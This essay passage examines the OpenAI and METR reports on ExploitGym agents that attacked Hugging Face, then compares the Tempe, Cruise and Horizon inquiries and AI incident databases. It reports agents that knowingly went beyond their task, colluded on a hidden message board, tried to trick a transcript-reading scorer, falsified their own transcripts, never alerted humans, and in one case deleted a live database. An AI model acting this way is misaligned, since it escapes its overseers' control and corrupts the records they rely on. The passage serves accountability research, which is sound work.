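| 27 June | An alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
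| 4–5 July | The server failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses; testing resumed on 7 July |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It writes that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance, although responders had identified one on 27 June. OpenAI does not say why the information did not reach them, who approved the restart or what that person knew. It is reviewing those processes separately.

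A better response might have prevented the breach. Stopping the June run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started later, on the rebuilt server. But a manager who understood what the earlier agents had done would plausibly have delayed the restart or watched the new runs closely. To judge how likely that was, a forum would need to hear from the people who made the decision.

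OpenAI makes its own but-for claim. It says its current monitoring system, which uses models to read agents' chains of thought, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is a good argument for the new system, but an alert can prevent a breach only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

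The company also reports preliminary tests in which the instructions and software from its products reduced attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. It does not say which model it tested. The research model, which did most of the damage, had been out of use since 25 July, so the result may not apply to it.

OpenAI looked for the cause in training by searching old training records, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, and found a clearer pattern than Anthropic had. In runs that contributed to the research model, cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to exchange, rose sharply. In one task, an agent obtained the hidden program it was meant to recreate, copied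 it and received a reward. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents had access to a message board and the internet.

All of this evidence fits the explanation that training reinforced the habits behind the attack, but it is still correlational, and each of OpenAI's charts covers a single training run. A proper but-for test would require training a comparable model without the faulty tasks, which OpenAI does not report doing.

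Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt given to the agents and the examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference. The outside report partly fills both gaps. It reproduces many messages and shows that the agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

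### How the outside investigators worked

The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

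The original plan allowed for only one two-day visit. On that visit OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR then offered OpenAI a choice between providing fuller data and publishing sooner with a clear caveat. OpenAI chose to publish sooner. On the second visit the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

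OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set. The true share could be as low as about 95 per cent, so few relevant agents can have been missing. Other inquiries could also check one record against another in this way, if a second record exists.

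The extra data changed the investigators' findings. They learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

### What the investigators established

The table lists the main findings and how firmly the evidence supports each one.

| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Board records and a search of all transcripts | Strong in outline, but the second number depends on a language model's labels |
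| The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent | Transcripts | Strong, though other models may have played a small part |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Written reasoning in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts | Strong that it was common, but there is no exact rate |
| No agent tried to alert a person, and at most six considered it | A search of all transcripts | Fairly strong, though the search may have missed cases |
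| Most agents wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked | A language model's labels for 100 agents | Moderate, because nobody checked the labels in detail |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks | Several searches | Tentative, because subtle deception is hard to find |

The third finding makes an innocent explanation unlikely. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission. In this incident, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did.

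The outside inquiry corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but the investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents held back from using this method because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The investigators told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick this scorer.

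Many agents had both aims. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the language model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled understanding the scorer as the primary motive for about 60. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents that already had the answer.

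OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. They might not have attacked Hugging Face if the instructions had explained how scoring worked. Investigators could test this by adding that explanation and rerunning the agents, much as Anthropic edited the transcript of Claude Mythos 5. METR could not do so because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and, by its account, barred even its own researchers from using it.

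### What they could not establish

The investigators did not have the main model, so they had to rely on its written reasoning to explain why it acted as it did. Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from that kind of evidence in July, and corrected it after doing reruns.

OpenAI also set the dates of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The investigators therefore could not say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. By agreement, they also did not examine how it arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned remedies would succeed, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects.

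Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded result of a command was not the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might leave no trace. They think such undetected falsification is unlikely because they would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality.

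The two reports seem to conflict on whether tampering affected the logs. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as the actual record. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. The investigators could not settle this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit. A court or regulator would have to resolve the conflict before relying on either set of logs.

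The analysis was another weakness. Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators missed some of these errors at first and expect that others remain.

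The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

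GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators, though they saw no specific sign of this. Another developer's model could have provided a partial check, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. The investigators had little choice but to use AI for work on this scale, and they are open about the consequences. Even so, the numbers in their report deserve less confidence than those in a similar report on a smaller incident where people had read all the transcripts.

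### The dispute over independence

An investigation is independent if the organisation being investigated neither employs nor controls the people who conduct it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work and is funded by donations, although AI companies, including OpenAI, provide the access and computing credits it uses in its research. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as an adviser to the company and its lawyers.

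OpenAI's control over the investigation is the more serious objection, because a company with such control can shape what readers learn without changing any facts. OpenAI set the period, had to agree to the questions, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the finished report. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning verbatim. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

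METR did keep the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report acknowledging it. METR says OpenAI had not. It also credits the company with sharing unredacted transcripts, answering questions during a busy period and inviting the investigators back twice. OpenAI could have refused all of this, and the second and third visits made the report less comfortable for the company.

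METR also makes the unusual admission that its investigators knew a bad experience might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, which seems credible for the main findings because several were unwelcome to OpenAI. Their assurance is less convincing about emphasis, because readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. A public list of the changes OpenAI requested, with confidential details removed, would let readers judge for themselves.

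An outside reviewer can check a company's redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the company redacted the outsider's document.

METR was not a full forum by Bovens's definition. It could ask questions and publish its judgement, but OpenAI had no duty to answer. METR explained in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it never meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's report is better understood as evidence that a forum with the power to require answers could use.

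### Questions and access for later inquiries

METR had published a proposal for such inquiries in late July, shortly before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should determine which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded with one another. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address its causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, though METR accepts that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner.

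The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. Six dealt with the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. METR concluded that it had, since its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's tasks are impossible by the intended method, and agents given impossible tasks search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI's figure may be lower because the estimate was too high, or because models got some of their correct answers by cheating.

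The impossible tasks were probably a cause. But asking about them puts the focus on the people who designed the test, while the questions about training and remedies, which concern OpenAI's own decisions, were left to OpenAI.

Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for its inquiry into the four Claude incidents. It will let its employees share confidential information with METR and intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that METR will also be able to sample from the models, which would make reruns possible.

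| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic's announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | Every model involved | Not the main model | Sampling access |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July or later | All, including some from outside the incident dates |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Searches of training data, ideally also retraining without part of it | Outside the scope | Not specified |
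| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

Preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps in a company's own investigation. In August, before METR began its work, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR when it found a set that its own search had missed. The fourth incident was in that set.

On 5 December 2026, METR's homepage featured the OpenAI investigation and an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but no report on the Anthropic incidents. The homepage shows only some of METR's work, so a report could have appeared elsewhere. If the eight weeks began in September, they ended in November unless the two organisations agreed to an extension.

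## Accident investigations and public inquiries with legal powers

METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. Some investigators have legal powers to compel people to provide records and testimony. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has such powers, and in 2018 it investigated the first death caused by a self-driving test car. A British public inquiry has used similar powers to examine faulty accounting software. By contrast, after a 2023 crash in San Francisco, regulators initially depended on the account of the company involved.

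### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that can subpoena witnesses and records. Its investigators interviewed Vasquez and other staff, examined the car and obtained comprehensive data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that data to reconstruct the last few seconds before impact.

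| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | A bicycle, first stationary, then travelling in the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
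| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | One-second pause before any emergency action |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle in the car's path | Warning sound and a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added a one-second pause before hard braking because it worried about false alarms, and the software did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

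The late recognition probably mattered more than the pause, even though the pause sounds like the worst of these decisions. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's own simulation, its updated software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. These are but-for claims from companies testing their own products, and Volvo also assumed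 that its sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB concluded only that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

Vasquez told investigators that moments before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events. The tablet's data showed no such activity. A camera inside the car showed that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and had looked down again six seconds before impact. Records police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said at her sentencing that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program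 on another phone. The camera's angle did not show where her phone was, so what she was looking at remained in dispute despite the other evidence.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB ends an investigation by stating a probable cause and listing contributing factors separately. It found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her.

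The board identified several contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

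The findings on Uber come from company records and interviews. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no manager dedicated to safety. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It could review video of its operators but seldom did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the same route 73 times. Arizona had no special requirements for companies that tested with an operator on board.

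This is a much fuller account of an organisation's decisions than METR could give of OpenAI's, but ranking the causes is a weakness of the format. The board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. If Volvo's simulation is right, the factory braking would probably have done the same. The operator's inattention and the lack of factory braking could then both be but-for causes, and the board members chose one as the probable cause by judgement, not by a formula like those that Halpern and others have proposed. Readers may take the ranking as a measure of blame. NHPR, for instance, reported that the board had found Vasquez's inattention to be "the main cause". In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash predictable and applied the phrase "automation complacency" to both Vasquez and Uber's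 decision to drop the second operator.

### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the question of charges to another county. In a one-page letter in March 2019, that county's attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and she decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a colleague.

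Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had already used the crash as an example of a wider pattern in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank, yet early news coverage focused on the operators' mistakes.

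The comparison fits Tempe only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading information, whereas Vasquez had an unobstructed view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds and was knowingly breaking a rule, so she was not powerless. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had designed her job, removed the colleague beside her and rarely checked on her. The only person prosecutors charged was Vasquez, the employee with the least say over how the tests were run, so the punishment does not match the causal findings.

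There may be good reasons for this. Criminal law requires more than a contribution to a death, and it is easier to prove that one person watched a phone than that a company's neglect of safety amounted to a crime. Elish was also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages, although litigants can generally use the investigators' separate factual reports. The usual defence of this rule is that people speak more openly to investigators whose conclusions cannot be used against them. The drawback is that the most complete account of Uber's role had no direct legal effect on the company.

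### Cruise's account of its own crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the event as a side collision and did not detect her underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

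Cruise reported the crash to regulators, but early on it told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). These accounts omitted that the car had then dragged her, which was the part of the crash most clearly attributable to Cruise's own technology. By the end of October, regulators were accusing the company of withholding this information, and California had suspended its permit to operate without drivers.

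Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its conduct. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) says that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash the next day, and that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected the video to show it. Poor internet connections interfered with some of these showings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them, as SiliconANGLE reported in *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024).

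This finding should be read alongside Cruise's admission to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal case while a company meets certain conditions, Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to pay $500,000. According to the US Department of Justice, Cruise had filed the false report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, without disclosing the dragging. The company had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

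The two conclusions may be compatible. The law firm considered a series of meetings and messages involving many employees, while the charge concerned one written report, and no court tested the evidence at trial. Still, the authorities with power to punish obtained a harsher conclusion than the company's own lawyers reached.

Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted as another limitation that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Smith also noted that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, due 30 days after the crash. The omission was therefore temporary, which made it less serious in one respect, but regulators had needed the information while they were deciding whether the cars could stay on the road.

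The investigators had a cooperative client and a large collection of documents, but according to a later reconstruction in Fortune (2024), they could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening.

Some people thought the criticism of Cruise reflected a clash of cultures. Luu, a software engineer who condensed the report for other engineers, argued that the conduct it condemned was normal in technology companies and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, that is a stronger reason for mandatory reporting than for leniency. Cruise was in an accountability relationship throughout, by Bovens's definition, because regulators could question it, judge it and suspend its permit. But the account Cruise gave was incomplete, and a forum that receives an incomplete account can confidently misjudge what happened.

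### The Post Office and its computer records

The Horizon scandal involved ordinary software. From 1999 the Post Office, owned by the British government, used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall. Errors in Horizon made it report shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted people for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

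Much of the criticism since then has concerned the legal presumption in England and Wales that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this requirement on the Law Commission's advice, though the Solicitors Journal considers the Commission's reasoning mistaken.

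The presumption leaves defendants in a difficult position. A subpostmaster could see that the figures were wrong but not why. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, engineers' notes and complaints from other branches where evidence of a fault would be. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

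It is harder to say how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone cited it. The Post Office's failure to disclose known faults may have done more damage, since contrary evidence defeats the presumption and disclosure would have supplied some. The presumption may still have influenced how lawyers and judges approached these cases without anyone mentioning it. The OpenAI incident, in which agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, shows why the presumption matters for AI.

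More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In September 2020 the government set up an inquiry without legal powers, led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. In June 2021 the government made it a statutory inquiry, which can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The inquiry has since held 226 days of hearings, heard from 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, an article by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen.

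In July 2025 Williams published the first volume of his final report, which covers the human cost and compensation. He concluded that Post Office managers should have known Horizon was faulty while they were insisting it was accurate. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and he saw a "real possibility" that 13 had died by suicide because of what happened to them. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for being needlessly adversarial over compensation.

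That volume left the wider question of who was responsible for the failures to a later volume. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the report would appear in September at the earliest, and probably later. The police were waiting for it before recommending any charges. An inquiry of this kind has no power to determine civil or criminal liability, so even if it found against a manager, prosecutors would have to prove their case separately.

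### The stalled reform of the presumption

In January 2025, the UK government asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It closed the call that April and by March 2026 had not changed the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a House of Lords discussion of an amendment on computer evidence, which drew support from several parties. Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was clear and complained that ministers had had long enough to consider it.

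There is a practical case for keeping some version of the rule. Almost every prosecution now includes digital records, and routine trials could become much slower if the prosecution had to prove that every phone, till and breath-testing device worked. Baroness Kidron acknowledged that ministers had raised the sheer number of computers as a problem, but she asked how defendants could contest an error without access to the system that had produced it. Giving defendants that access would address the weakness Horizon exposed, and would do so more directly than abolishing the presumption. Speeches in the debate suggest that the government preferred to amend the rules of criminal procedure. Kidron called this a "quick fix", and another peer objected that it would leave the presumption in place.

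The minister Lord Stockwood has also promised to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. By September 2026, however, the government that launched the consultation had left office, and the official page still listed it as a closed call for evidence, the label the government uses before it publishes an outcome.

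### What legal powers change

The three inquiries differed in more than their powers, so a comparison can only be suggestive.

| | NTSB on Tempe | Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Horizon inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Vehicle data, video, phone records and interviews, backed by subpoena power | 88 interviewees and over 200,000 documents, with the client's consent | 298 witnesses and over 270,000 documents, backed by power to compel |
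| Time taken | 20 months | Under four months | Nearly five years to the first volume |
| Independence | Federal agency | Law firm working for Cruise and GM | Retired judge whom the government appointed |
| Use in court | Barred as evidence in suits for damages | No special bar | Cannot determine liability |

Investigations with and without legal powers differ less in their access to documents than one might expect, because a company can open its files voluntarily if it thinks this will help. Legal powers matter most when the company would prefer to stop cooperating. Cruise could define the task of its lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, and OpenAI could exclude training from METR's inquiry, but Uber could not have kept its safety culture out of the NTSB's report. Cruise did not control every decision about its lawyers' report, however. It noted in a filing with California's utilities commission that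 a judge had ordered it to submit the report with its proposed settlement.

The official inquiries were much slower, and some subpostmasters died before they received compensation. Lord Beamish told the Lords that another case, which arose from an older Post Office system called Capture, was only then reaching the Court of Appeal. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting. But a slow final report need not delay every improvement. The NTSB told Uber about safety problems during its investigation, and by December 2018, almost a year before the report appeared, Uber had restored the second operator, reactivated Volvo's braking and changed its own software. Williams likewise issued an interim report on compensation in 2023.

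These legal powers do not oblige anyone to act on a recommendation. Officials in Pennsylvania told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced their guidance on testing, which they published in 2018. Arizona, where Herzberg died, had made no changes by the time the board reported.

Inquiries with legal powers also tend to begin only after serious harm. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's, so they provided little evidence about Uber's software. But the 18 operators caught breaking the phone rule were direct evidence of a problem with its supervision. An outside inquiry into those violations could have found much of what the NTSB found before anyone died. Proposals for a permanent board to investigate AI incidents are partly meant to allow earlier inquiries, as when aviation investigators examine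 near misses. Even a well-funded board could study only a small fraction of cases in this depth, and the most harmful cases are poor evidence of how often less serious failures occur.

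## Incident databases and what they show in aggregate

Incident databases cover thousands of cases in much less detail than an investigation like the NTSB's. They help identify recurring kinds of failure, but they are poor evidence of how often AI systems fail or why a particular system failed.

### How the main collections gather cases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020 and is modeled on aviation's shared safety records. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news story, and human editors decide whether to accept it. They group all the reports of an event under one incident number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that they do this partly because people often disagree about how to describe an event fairly.

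The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect news stories in many languages. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, has human editors and also covers public controversies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares entries with "agent" in the title from June 2026 copies of the two human-edited databases, AIAAIC and the AIID. AIAAIC had 20 such entries and the AIID had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both, so a search of one database would have missed many cases.

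The newest collection covers only AI agents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a source and a verbatim quotation, which prove that somebody made the claim but not that it is true.

| Collection | How cases enter | What counts | Size |
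|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors review public submissions | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | 1,505 incidents in June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software searches the news | Harm that occurred (incidents) and potential harm (hazards) | Up to 435 incidents a month |
| AIAAIC | Editors select from public sources | Public events that caused or could have caused harm, and controversies | 2,249 entries in June 2026 |
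| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search 17 types of source | Agent failures, attacks, vulnerabilities and research demonstrations | 487 records up to September 2026 |

The definitions differ most on near misses. If an AI system nearly injures someone, the AIID can list the event as an incident, but the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions also require actual harm, and reporting laws are often narrower still.

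### How the databases label causes

The AIID hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. One sorts incidents by the type of harm. Another, from MIT, records whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and at what stage of the system's life it happened.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the scheme most concerned with technical causes. An annotator first works out from the news reports what the system was for, then looks up earlier incidents involving similar systems. The annotator uses these incidents and expert knowledge to infer which technology the system used and why it failed, marking each label "known" if nearly certain and "potential" if likely but less certain.

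In the first 41 incidents, 49 per cent of the labels were "known" and 51 per cent "potential". This split probably overstates how well the causes were established, because it appears to include labels for the system's purpose, which is nearly always known. On average, an incident had 1.20 labels for purpose, 2.43 for technology and 3.78 for causes. If every purpose label was "known", only about 39 per cent of the other labels were. The share was probably lower still for causes, because outsiders seldom know them.

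The method is also partly circular. If annotators label a face-recognition failure as "distributional bias" because earlier face-recognition failures had that label, the count for that cause rises without any new evidence. Anyone counting causes should therefore leave out the "potential" labels or report them separately. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has yet applied any of the AIID's schemes to the whole database.

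Kumar and colleagues label each of their 487 records by who acted. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and a researcher had only prompted a response in two. These labels prevent a user's mistake from being counted as an agent's action, but they do not explain why the agent acted. For 390 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguards worked.

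*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) accepts that some uncertainty about cause and severity is unavoidable when recording AI incidents. A more detailed record usually requires an official investigation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe a researcher who was able to identify 24 sources of risk in the Tempe crash because regulators had published detailed reports. Most incidents in the AIID have no such reports.

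### Recurring failures of AI agents

Wang and colleagues began with all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AIID. Searches by product, tag and title reduced these to 979, and removing duplicates left 950. After checking each against its sources, they kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed somebody who used or encountered it. They define agents broadly, including chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot.

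They identified 12 types of failure, and an incident could involve several. The most common, found in 261 incidents (38 per cent), was an agent going beyond what the user had asked. In 224 (32 per cent), users could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it. In 60, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved agents that worked largely on their own. One such agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

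To see what their searches had missed, Wang and colleagues examined 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 228, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents. But all 23 fitted the existing 12 types, so the list of types is more reliable than the percentages.

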